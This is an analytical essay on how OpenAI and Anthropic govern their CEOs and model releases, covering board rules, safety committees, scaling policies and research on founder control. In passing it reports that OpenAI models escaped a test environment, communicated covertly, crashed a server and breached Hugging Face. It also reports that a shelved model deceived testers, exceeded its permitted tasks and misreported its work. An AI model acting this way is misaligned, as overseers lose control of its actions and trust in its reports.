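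Critics call the rule entrenchment because it lets a minority keep a CEO whom most directors want to remove. With eight non-employee directors, three can block removal. Drecksler says most governance organizations regard supermajority rules as entrenchment, and cites a 2024 report by the proxy adviser ISS that just over a third of S&P 500 companies still had them. The comparison is loose because supermajority rules at listed companies usually apply to stockholder votes, not a board's decision to dismiss its CEO. The rule also entrenches the CEO only weakly if a bare majority of the Foundation can get around it.

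Altman's security probably depends more on who the directors are. Axios wrote in May 2025 that the nonprofit could dismiss its leadership again "in theory", but that its board was now "much more tightly under his control". Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, also saw little chance of another dramatic dismissal and thought the new directors were pressing the company harder to deliver returns. These are commentators' judgments, and outsiders can't tell directors who think Altman is a good CEO from directors who would never oppose him. The board has also changed since both articles appeared.

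Records from October 2025 could show which explanation of the two-thirds rule is better. OpenAI says the Foundation's board, which included Altman, unanimously approved the terms of the recapitalization. It would help to know whether he proposed the rule or took part in discussing it, and whether the directors considered an investigation or a notice period instead. Whether the rule covers other senior officers would also matter, because a board worried about rash dismissals has no obvious reason to protect only the CEO.

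The directors' later choices are also evidence of the rule's purpose. If they were worried about haste, they should be willing to add a fair procedure and then let a simple majority decide. Entrenchment would look more likely if they raised the threshold again, made the bylaw harder to repeal, or required a supermajority at the Foundation. Based on what is public now, the rule looks like mild entrenchment, because it can block a majority that has investigated carefully but doesn't require a larger majority to investigate.

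### A stock-market listing

OpenAI may soon have another chance to revise its rules. ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reports that the company submitted preliminary documents for a public offering on June 8. SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date* cites a Financial Times report that Altman thinks a listing is unlikely before 2027. Because the filing is confidential, the public can't yet see whether OpenAI plans to change the Class N rights or the rule on dismissing its CEO. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that the Foundation's powers over directors, and the contract that supports its safety committee, will stay in place.

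Even if OpenAI left both rules alone, a listing would make it slightly easier for other stockholders to remove the directors the Foundation appoints. The Foundation can appoint directors however few ordinary shares it owns, but its ordinary shares help it block their removal. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, which gave the new investors about 14% of the company. If the Foundation bought none of those shares, its stake fell from 26% to about 22%. Removing directors against its wishes would then take the votes of about 86% of the other shares, down from 90%, and selling stock to the public would lower that percentage further.

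Stockholders could use this power to protect a CEO who makes them money. Suppose six of the eight non-employee directors were preparing to dismiss Altman. Two thirds of the stockholders could remove three of the six, the most they may remove from a nine-member board in a year. That would leave three critics among five non-employee directors, one short of the four needed to dismiss him. The Foundation could restore the majority by appointing three new critics, if its own board still had the votes.

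OpenAI could also move the two-thirds rule from its bylaws into its charter before it sells shares. The directors would then need a stockholder vote to repeal it. The attorneys general receive 21 days' notice of any charter amendment that materially reduces the Class N rights, but this amendment might not qualify, because the Foundation would still appoint every director.

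## Who decides whether a dangerous model is trained or released

Directors who object to one model may not want to lose their CEO over it. Dismissing Sam Altman could require six votes on OpenAI Group's board and drive away much of the staff, while cancelling a release would delay the company. A power to overrule a founder on a single decision should therefore be easier to use than a power to dismiss the founder.

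Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic each finish a model that can break into reasonably well-defended computer networks without human help. At both companies, managers assess the danger and the CEO has the main say on whether to release the model. A committee of OpenAI's directors also has explicit power to block the release, while at Anthropic that would probably take a majority of the whole board.

### How a release reaches OpenAI's safety committee

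OpenAI's managers follow its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a policy on models that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Under the policy, OpenAI tracks three abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release. If a model reaches "Critical", it also needs them during development, and the policy requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified those safeguards.

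The model in the example would probably count as High, so OpenAI could release it if its safeguards were good enough. The decision would go through four steps.

1. OpenAI's staff test the model against the thresholds.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments, reviews the safeguards. It can recommend release, more testing or stronger protections.
3. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation. According to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, the final decision belongs to the CEO or someone the CEO designates.
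4. The Safety and Security Committee, whose members are directors of the OpenAI Foundation, oversees that decision and can halt the release.

Altman and people who work for him take the first three steps, so the committee is the first body that could tell him no.

The committee was weaker at first. When OpenAI (2024) announced it in May 2024, Altman was one of its four members, and it could only make recommendations to the full board. Altman left the committee in September 2024, and Zico Kolter, who runs Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department, became chair. Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman* reports that, at the same time, the committee gained the power to hold back launches.

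A year later the attorneys general made that power harder to remove. Under the California Attorney General's agreement with OpenAI, the committee can halt a release even if the company's own thresholds permit it. The Foundation and OpenAI Group had to sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, and the state receives a copy. The Foundation must also warn the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told KPBS (2025) that the deal was meant to give the committee a "pretty active role."

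An approval right and a power to halt could produce different results when the committee is split. If a release needs the committee's approval, a deadlock blocks it. If the committee can only halt a release, the model goes out unless enough members agree to stop it in time. The agreement mentions both powers, and OpenAI hasn't published the contract.

Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial in May 2026 suggests that OpenAI does wait for the committee before releasing models. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", and that its requests for more data before a "final review" had delayed others. He said nobody had pushed back. This is the best public evidence that anyone outside management has delayed a model at either company. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or what worried the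 committee. And if nobody pushed back, these cases don't show whether the committee could stop a CEO who refused to wait.

If Altman refused and released the model, the Foundation could sue OpenAI Group for breaking the contract or replace its directors. California could also go to court, because OpenAI assured the state that the committee had this authority. OpenAI could then withdraw the model if it ran on the company's own computers, but couldn't undo any harm the model had already caused. These remedies would probably deter a CEO who wanted to keep his job, since defying the committee would give the Foundation's directors a clear reason to act against him.

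Altman might do better to seek a friendlier committee. California requires the chair to stay off OpenAI Group's board but has no such rule for the other members. Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, who joined the committee in 2024, also serve on the company's board. If they are still members alongside Kolter and Paul Christiano, three of the five also have duties to the business. They must ignore stockholders' returns on safety matters in both roles. But Ellen Aprill, the charity law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that for directors on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

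### Whether the committee knows enough to intervene

An AI model can cause harm before its developer decides whether to release it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain's chronology begins on May 12, when agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart started communicating on an improvised message board. On June 27, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on July 4. The company patched it and resumed cyber evaluations three days later. After the attack, OpenAI took a week to realize that its models were responsible.

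OpenAI's employees made all these decisions about unreleased models, so a power to halt releases would have come too late. The committee also oversees safety practices during development, and it could probably have ordered employees to stop the evaluation. But California's agreement expressly mentions only the power to halt a release. It would be safer to state explicitly that the committee can halt training and testing too.

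Even with that power, the committee would have needed to know about the message board or the crashed server. OpenAI hasn't said whether anyone told the committee about either before the attack, but it has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation. The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation has any staff of its own to help them supervise the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that OpenAI Group "ensures safety" and described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization".

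The Foundation could fix this if its directors wanted to. Under the California Attorney General's terms, OpenAI Group must provide the staff, research access and other resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, without charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The committee could therefore ask for a dozen engineers to watch the company's tests, and OpenAI's managers would have no right to refuse if the Foundation's board supported the request. Borrowed employees would still depend on OpenAI for their careers, so the committee might prefer to hire its own.

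The state might not learn of a dangerous model in time either. Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of one of the Foundation's committees must be available twice a year. OpenAI must give the office timely information about its operations, but it doesn't have to notify the office before releasing a model.

### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic's equivalent of the Preparedness Framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under version 3.0, as described in Conservative Free Press' *Trillion-Dollar Gamble on AI Doom*, named internal officers assess the risk of catastrophe, and reviewers comment on their reports. Amodei, as CEO, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer then give final approval. The board and the Trust receive the approved reports and the reviewers' comments.

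If both Amodei and the officer must approve, the officer can block him on paper. But the officer works for the company Amodei runs, and would need the board's protection after delaying a launch worth billions of dollars.

The board's role is less clear. Directors of a public benefit corporation may stop a release for the public's benefit, but the law doesn't require managers to ask them first. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen "any explicit mandate" in the prospectus for managers to defer to the board on such decisions.

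Anthropic's directors can stop a release with four votes if all seven are present. Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL. Anthropic hasn't announced that the committee can halt a release by itself. If it can't, Narasimhan and Liddell would need to persuade two more directors.

The trustees have no veto. A trustee alarmed by a risk report would have to persuade the others to press the directors they elect. This could work in a dispute that lasts for months, but it is much less useful if Amodei has approved a launch that is only days away.

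Anthropic's directors have to act to stop a release, while OpenAI's committee may be able to stop one by withholding its approval. The difference could matter a great deal when part-time directors receive a long technical report in the week that a competitor launches a model. They may not understand the report well enough to order a stop, but they would probably know that they weren't ready to approve the release.

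Anthropic could close most of this gap without changing its charter. Its board could pass a resolution requiring approval from the board or its safety committee before the company releases any model above a certain level of risk. Directors elected by the Trust hold four of the seven seats, so they could pass it even if Amodei and the other founders' directors voted against it. They would also need to make sure that whoever approves releases has help from people who can question the company's tests.

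### Safety policies that companies can rewrite

Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, when the company was worth about $4 billion, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. The policy sorted models into safety levels, and Anthropic promised to define the fourth level by the time a model reached the third. Managers loosened this promise before the larger change in 2026. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections in May 2025 but hadn't defined the fourth level in the detail it had promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and said a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic also said its current policy defined which capabilities would put a model at the fourth level.

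The February 2026 rewrite went further and dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to the blog Parallax, Anthropic now has to stop only if it is leading the race to build advanced AI and the risk of catastrophe is material. Under that rule, a company in second place never has to stop, however dangerous its model is. If two companies each believed the other was ahead, both could follow the rule and continue.

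Parallax attributes part of the explanation to Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky, who said the strict pledge had pressured staff to play down what their models could do. This is a serious problem with any rule that heavily penalizes an honest test result, but it is a better argument for giving the testing to people who would lose nothing from a pause than for removing the pledge. Anthropic also argued that its stricter requirements needed coordination across the industry. That is a stronger reason, because the public may gain little if one careful company stops and less careful ones don't.

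There is no public sign that a director or trustee demanded the rewrite or tried to prevent it. The rewrite took effect on February 24, seven weeks before Anthropic announced that the Trust's directors had become a majority, so those directors couldn't have blocked it without help from others on the board. They have had the votes to press for the old pledge since April. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, published in July, considers five things that might make Anthropic delay its next training run. It dismisses four, including the scaling policy, but expresses some hope for the fifth, a board that answers to something other than the share price.

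OpenAI has kept its stricter policy but added a weaker one. In May 2026 it published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53, California's AI safety law, and with a European code of practice. According to Not For Private Gain's comparison, the new framework leaves out the promise to stop development at the Critical level and mostly covers models that OpenAI releases to outsiders. OpenAI faces penalties under SB 53 if it breaks the new framework, so promises that appear only in the old policy have less legal support.

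SB 53 largely enforces rules that each company writes for itself. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that companies need only "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". His group claimed in February that OpenAI had failed to do even this when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The state attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the law. Penalties could run into millions of dollars, which is a small sum for OpenAI.

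OpenAI's Charter contains an older promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious competitor, and start helping it, if that competitor comes close to building AGI first. California's agreement with OpenAI requires the company to keep the Charter as its statement of principles. But OpenAI has said little publicly about how it would carry out the promise, and nobody outside the company knows who would decide that a competitor was close enough.

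### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. The paused training used reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by receiving rewards for successful attempts. OpenAI had just found that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and it was still dealing with the breach at Hugging Face.

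Managers described the pause as their own policy. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research and safety, as saying that people would be "unable to proceed with their workloads" until training runs met the new requirements. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, said it was urgent to prepare for similar developments outside OpenAI. Neither is quoted as saying that the Safety and Security Committee ordered the pause.

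Managers also decided when to end the pause. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28. OpenAI has since designated Astra as Critical without first updating the Preparedness Framework to specify the safeguards that such a model needs. Read literally, the framework required a halt until OpenAI had specified them. OpenAI could answer that it had announced new safeguards on August 18 and was applying them to Astra, which is the purpose of the rule even if the document was out of date. The critics reply that the company was improvising safeguards just as it needed them. A committee with an approval right should settle this kind of dispute, but OpenAI hasn't said whether Kolter's committee did.

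OpenAI paused again in September, when it halted training of some of its most advanced models after further security problems. Then, on September 28, it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It sometimes went beyond the tasks it had permission to do, and sometimes misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

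Jain describes this as a decision by the company, both in Rai's article and in Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. Neither article mentions the board or the committee. Without more evidence, the shelving shows only that OpenAI's managers were willing to give up a launch, which is to their credit, and not that anyone could have forced them to.

A veto can influence decisions without being used. Managers who expect Kolter to reject a model may shelve it first, and nobody outside OpenAI would see his influence. This is plausible, especially since the committee had already delayed two models. But the managers also had commercial reasons. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a poor product for customers who want it to work on company files unsupervised. OpenAI was also under heavy scrutiny after the summer's incidents, so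 even an executive who cared only about sales might have made the same choice.

The most informative test of the committee's power would be a model that customers love but that is dangerous mainly to other people. If the CEO wanted to release it and the committee refused, outsiders could see whether the committee could really stop the release. None of the pauses of 2026 was known to be such a case.

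### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

In September 2026, as part of a call to slow AI development, Amodei proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic committed to this on its own. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

Evaluators inside a company could learn of a danger weeks before a release decision. At OpenAI, for example, they might have noticed the message board in May or disagreed in June with the advice to let the cyber evaluation continue. They would help more if they could go straight to OpenAI's committee or Anthropic's trustees and supply the technical knowledge those part-time bodies most need. If they report only to managers, they may repeat warnings that managers have already heard from their own staff.

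Evaluators still couldn't stop a founder unless a contract or the company's governing documents gave them that power. On Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic accepts the evaluators but won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. An evaluator could therefore report that a model was dangerous, and Amodei could agree but keep training it because a rival was ahead. A company that invites evaluators voluntarily can also ask them to leave, though doing so after a bad report would look terrible.

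Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and three other companies signed an accord at the White House on September 29 that covers internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes these commitments, which are voluntary and unenforceable in court. OpenAI and Anthropic already had board committees for safety. A new committee could make more difference at SpaceX, which owns xAI, but its members would be directors whom Musk can replace. They could advise him to hold back a model but could do little if he disagreed.

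The auditor may be more useful, because many open questions at these companies are about whether managers followed their own rules. An auditor with access to the records could establish whether anyone told OpenAI's committee about the message board, or who at Anthropic approved a risk report and when. If auditors published their findings, California could use them to enforce SB 53, and a founder who had ignored the company's safety framework might face a penalty, though a founder who expected this could rewrite the framework first.

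## Does founder control protect a mission? Evidence from other companies

Supporters of founder control expect a founder who is hard to remove to keep the company committed to its mission, though supporters of mission boards doubt this. AI companies are too few to settle the argument, and their governance arrangements are only a few years old. But thousands of other companies have given insiders extra votes or replaced a founder as CEO, and economists have studied the results.

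Nearly all of this research measures returns, market value or survival. It helps show whether founder control harms investors, but it is only weak evidence on whether that control keeps a company to its mission.

### Returns after a listing

Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, counted 9,343 US operating companies that went public between 1980 and 2025. About 10% of them had dual-class stock, meaning at least two classes of shares with different voting rights, as SpaceX has. In 2025 the figure was 41%, and 15 of that year's 31 technology companies had dual-class stock.

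Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, also calculated the three-year returns of investors who bought at the end of the first day's trading. The last column compares these returns with those of established companies of similar size and ratio of market value to book value.

| Companies listed 1980–2024 | Number | Average three-year return | Difference from similar companies |
|---|---|---|---|
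| Technology, dual-class | 309 | 42.7% | +18.6 points |
| Technology, single-class | 3,025 | 19.7% | −2.4 points |
| Other, dual-class | 615 | 22.9% | −12.1 points |
| Other, single-class | 5,304 | 17.0% | −13.8 points |

*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cited the technology figures when Anthropic published its prospectus. Those figures give investors little reason to fear dual-class stock in general. But a few very successful companies can raise the average across 309 companies, and many dual-class companies have no controlling founder. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026), a survey of the research, cites a study of listings from 1988 to 2017 in which only about a third of the dual-class companies had a founder as CEO or chair.

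Returns can also look normal when founder control does harm. Suppose a company would be worth $100 million with an ordinary board, but investors expect its founder to waste $20 million. They pay $80 million, and if the founder wastes exactly what they expected, they earn an ordinary return. Smart, Thirumalai and Zutter found a pattern like this among 2,622 companies that listed in the 1990s. The dual-class ones sold at lower prices relative to earnings, but their later returns weren't unusually low. A review of many studies on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2020) also found that dual-class companies had lower valuations, but that their operating performance was better and their returns were at least as good.

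### How the value of founder control changes with age

Market value partly avoids this problem because it reflects the losses investors expect. Researchers usually use Tobin's q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the value of its assets.

*The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2018) compares dual-class companies with single-class companies that were similar in industry, size and profitability when they listed. At the end of the listing year, the dual-class companies had valuations, measured by Tobin's q, about 14% higher than their matches. This advantage then shrank, and after seven to nine years their valuations were lower. The early advantage was largest at companies with relatively young founders in senior management. Insiders tended to sell shares while keeping their votes, and valuations fell most where the gap between votes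 and ownership had widened.

These companies chose their own voting structures, so the structures may not have caused the later fall in share prices. Investors may have been so eager to buy shares in some companies that the founders could demand both a high price and extra votes. When the enthusiasm faded, the price would have fallen with or without the extra votes.

Kim, Levit and Michaely (2019), in *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares*, studied companies that changed their share structure after listing. In records from 1971 to 2022, they found about 230 companies that adopted dual-class stock and 350 that abandoned it. In the year of the change, adopters gained 0.21 in Tobin's q relative to companies that stayed single-class, but this gain had essentially disappeared ten years later. The two groups had moved in parallel before the change, which makes it less likely that the adopters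 were already on a different path.

In their model, the benefit might fade because the founder diverts a growing share of the company's cash flow. A founder who puts in effort *x* produces cash flow of *xe*^(*gt*) in year *t*, where *g* is the growth rate, and diverts a share equal to *φ*(1 − *e*^(−*τt*)). This share starts at zero and rises towards a ceiling of *φ* at a speed set by *τ*. With single-class stock, shareholders can replace the founder once the hard work is done, and a founder who expects this works less hard. Permanent control leads the founder to work harder but also to take more each year.

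Suppose *φ* is 30%, *τ* is 0.1, and the security of permanent control makes the founder work hard enough to raise cash flow by 15%. After five years the founder diverts about 12%, and shareholders still receive slightly more than they would have with a replaceable founder. After ten years the founder diverts 19%, and shareholders receive about 7% less than they would have with a replaceable founder. Shareholders begin to do worse under permanent control just before the end of the sixth year.

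"Diversion" in this model includes projects that lose money but please the founder. A founder who refuses to sell a dangerous model because of the mission would lower shareholders' payouts, much as one who spends the money on a private jet would. So a falling q could mean that founders have become selfish, or that they are making sacrifices for a purpose investors don't share. Selfishness seems much more common among ordinary companies, but the data fit both explanations.

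Kim and his co-authors also found that companies produced more patents after adopting dual-class stock, and that the increase lasted. They treat patents as a sign of the founder's effort. At an AI company whose mission sometimes requires it to slow down, more patents wouldn't show that founder control was protecting the mission.

### The case for time limits

If founder control is worth most in the early years, it seems sensible to end it later. Founders rarely do so voluntarily. Cremers and colleagues found that only about 20% of dual-class companies moved to a single class within a decade of listing. They favor letting public shareholders vote in the seventh year on whether to keep the extra votes. Their evidence supports the period the Council of Institutional Investors wanted at SpaceX.

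Kim and colleagues warn that a founder who knows that control will end may invest less from the start, so the company could lose some of the early benefit too. When companies without a sunset gave up dual-class stock, their value fell at first. At companies with a sunset, the same change had no clear effect. The researchers suggest that the sunset had already weakened the founders' incentives, though investors may have already priced in the change.

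Belgium's parliament abolished dual-class stock in 1934, providing a rare test of what happens when companies are forced to give it up. Four years earlier, companies with such stock had made up half of the Belgian stock exchange by value. Adams and Ferreira report that share prices fell slightly at companies that had used the structure since incorporation and rose at those that had adopted it later. This fits the idea that extra votes help some companies and harm others. But the law affected every company at once, so other news that day could have moved the prices too.

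A seven-year sunset on founder control is at best a good average for investors. A founder could become a danger to the mission on the day of the listing, or never, and the timing may have nothing to do with when the shares start to trade at a discount.

### Do extra votes keep founders in office?

Adams and Ferreira followed 3,290 companies that listed between 2000 and 2025. On average, the CEO at the time of listing spent 6.2 of the next ten years in the job at dual-class companies and 6.5 at single-class ones, a difference too small to be meaningful. Among founders, the difference was about seven weeks. Founders stayed about a year longer than other CEOs, whether or not they had extra votes.

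*CEO Turnover at Dual-Class Firms* (Aran, Broughman and Pollman, 2025) compared 79 venture-backed dual-class companies with similar single-class ones. The median CEO lasted 5.6 years after listing at the dual-class companies and 4.4 years at the others. Acquisitions explained the whole gap, because 32% of the single-class companies were acquired, compared with 16% of the dual-class ones. Apart from acquisitions, CEOs left at about the same rate in both groups, and poor performance seemed to matter equally in both. Most departures at dual-class companies came well before any sunset provision took effect.

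This doesn't show that a board can dismiss a founder who controls the votes. The researchers counted both resignations and dismissals, and some founders with plenty of votes may have chosen to leave because they were tired or rich. A founder can also step down as CEO but still choose the directors. Founders do lose their jobs against their will, as Aran and Pollman emphasize in *Ousted*, but few of them can have had a veto like Musk's.

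The acquisition figures are the best evidence here that founder control might protect a mission. DeepMind's founders lost the power to set their own structure when they sold to Google, and a company that isn't acquired has no new owner who could change its purpose. But 79 companies is a small sample, and a founder with a majority can sell to anyone.

### What happens when investors replace a founder

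Companies that replace a founder tend to do worse afterwards, but investors are more likely to replace founders at companies that are already in trouble. Simply comparing these companies with ones that kept their founders can therefore make replacing a founder look harmful even when it helped.

Suppose there are 100 struggling startups, of which 10% would succeed under their founders, and 100 healthy ones, of which 50% would. Replacing the founder raises the chance of success by ten percentage points in both groups. Investors replace 80 founders at struggling startups and 20 at healthy ones. Of the startups with new leaders, 28% succeed (16 struggling and 12 healthy), compared with 42% of those that kept their founders. The startups that replaced their founders do worse overall, even though replacement helped, because most of them were already struggling.

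*Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (Ewens and Marx, 2017) studied 11,929 venture-backed companies founded between 1995 and 2008, about 15% of which replaced at least one founder. Fourteen states had changed how easily employers could enforce non-compete agreements, which stop workers from joining rivals. When enforcement became stricter, startups had fewer experienced executives to choose from, and investors replaced fewer founders. These legal changes had little to do with any particular startup's performance, which let Ewens and Marx separate the effect of replacing a founder from the reasons for doing it.

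In a simple comparison, replacing a founder was associated with a lower chance of a stock-market listing or an attractive acquisition. But when the analysis used the legal changes, replacing a founder made these outcomes more likely. The increase was larger when the founder held a top executive job, and it seemed larger when the founder left the company altogether. A CLS Blue Sky Blog article, *Prominent Investors Do Startups a Favor by Booting Their CEOs* (2016), makes a similar case for replacements at startups with well-known investors.

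The method has a weakness, since non-compete laws also affect how easily a startup can hire engineers and keep them from leaving for competitors. The result applies best to companies where the founder's staying or leaving depended on finding a good successor. OpenAI's directors had no such successor ready in 2023.

Other research suggests that losing a founder can hurt a company. Chen (2021), in *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder-CEOs*, studied 4,172 Danish startups and found that those that replaced the founder failed much more often, but the ones that survived grew considerably faster. The paper's explanation is that the worst and the best companies both come to need abilities their founders lack. Startups that lose a member of the founding team to an early death also tend to end up smaller, less productive and more likely to close. Deaths are better evidence of a founder's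 effect than dismissals because investors don't choose when they happen, but investors also can't line up a successor first.

For a mission-driven company, the larger problem is that these researchers measure success without considering whether a company kept to its mission. Google's purchase of DeepMind would count as an attractive acquisition, even though DeepMind's founders never got the independence they wanted. A new CEO who abandoned a company's purpose and sold the company at a high price would count as a success in a study like Ewens and Marx's.

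### Ben & Jerry's and its owners

When the founders of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's sold it to Unilever, a consumer goods company, in 2000, they left a board to protect its mission. The sale agreement gave this independent board primary responsibility for the brand's social mission and left finances and operations to Unilever, which also appointed the CEO. The board could therefore object to decisions about the mission, but it couldn't dismiss the CEO who carried them out.

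The arrangement came under severe strain in 2021, when Ben & Jerry's refused to keep selling ice cream in areas at the center of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Unilever responded by transferring the brand and distribution rights in those areas to its Israeli licensee. Since 2024 the independent board has been in litigation with its owner in a New York federal court, claiming that the owner undermined the board's authority and the mission.

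In December 2025, Unilever spun off its ice cream business, including Ben & Jerry's, as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum planned to appoint new directors, and the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, lost her position. Magnum said its changes followed the sale agreement and normal corporate practice. Marrow reports in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* that the charity funded by the brand joined the suit in 2026, saying Magnum had stopped its funding. Magnum said it was committed to continuing that funding.

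On August 21, 2026, the judge dismissed much of Ben & Jerry's lawsuit (Claims Journal, 2026, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*). The judge dismissed seven of the ten claims against Unilever and part of another (RetailDetail, *Un juge rejette la plupart des plaintes déposées par Ben & Jerry's*). The two claims left intact concern unpaid money, some owed to Ben & Jerry's and some to Palestinian almond growers. The case continues against Magnum, which welcomed the ruling (Mishra, 2026, *Magnum welcomes pruning of Ben & Jerry's lawsuit*).

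Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) reports that in September Magnum accused Mittal of having been "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" as chair. The accusation comes from one side in a lawsuit about the other, so it needs to be treated with caution. Members of a mission board can behave badly, but an owner who wants to weaken the board also has an obvious reason to accuse them of it.

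Ben Cohen, one of the two founders, campaigns against Magnum and wants to buy the brand back, but Magnum has repeatedly refused. His commitment has outlasted his control by 26 years, which is a reason to trust founders. If he and his co-founder had kept a majority of the votes, no owner could have replaced the chair against their wishes, though founders with a majority can also sell their shares.

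The Ben & Jerry's case is better evidence about weak mission boards than about mission boards in general. The company's directors had rights under a contract and had to sue when they thought the owner had broken it. Anthropic's Trust and the OpenAI Foundation can replace the directors who supervise the CEO, so they can act before going to court. It is probably also easier to prove that somebody owes money than that somebody has neglected a mission, so a contract probably protects a mission less well than it protects a payment.

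### What a study of missions would have to measure

To find out whether founder control protects a mission, researchers would need to record decisions in which the mission conflicted with profit. They could note what each company's charter required at the start, then look for refused contracts, delayed products, weakened policies and changes to the stated purpose. The people judging whether each company kept its promise shouldn't know who controlled it, because they might be more lenient toward a founder they admired.

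The records would have to include decisions that never became public, because a founder who quietly cancels a harmful product leaves less evidence than one who announces a sacrifice. Researchers would therefore need board minutes or interviews, and companies with something to hide would be the least likely to provide them.

Researchers would also have to deal with the kind of selection that Ewens and Marx faced. Founders who care about a mission may be more likely to demand control, or more likely to give it up because they distrust themselves. In either case, a simple comparison would mix the effect of control with the character of the people who sought it. A better study would examine companies where control changed for an unrelated reason, such as a founder's sudden death or a new law, and check whether their decisions about the mission changed too.

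A study comparing founder-controlled companies with companies that have mission boards would need a large sample. Suppose that founder-controlled companies seriously breach their missions in 5% of years and companies with mission boards do so in 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual statistical threshold, researchers would need about 435 company-years of each kind, even if every year were independent of the others. With ten AI companies of each kind, collecting that much data would take more than 40 years. Researchers would have to study other industries, perhaps newspapers whose founding families hold extra votes, or large Danish companies controlled by foundations, such as Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg. Even a clear result would apply only partly to AI companies, because a newspaper's broken promise is usually much easier to reverse than the release of a dangerous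 model.
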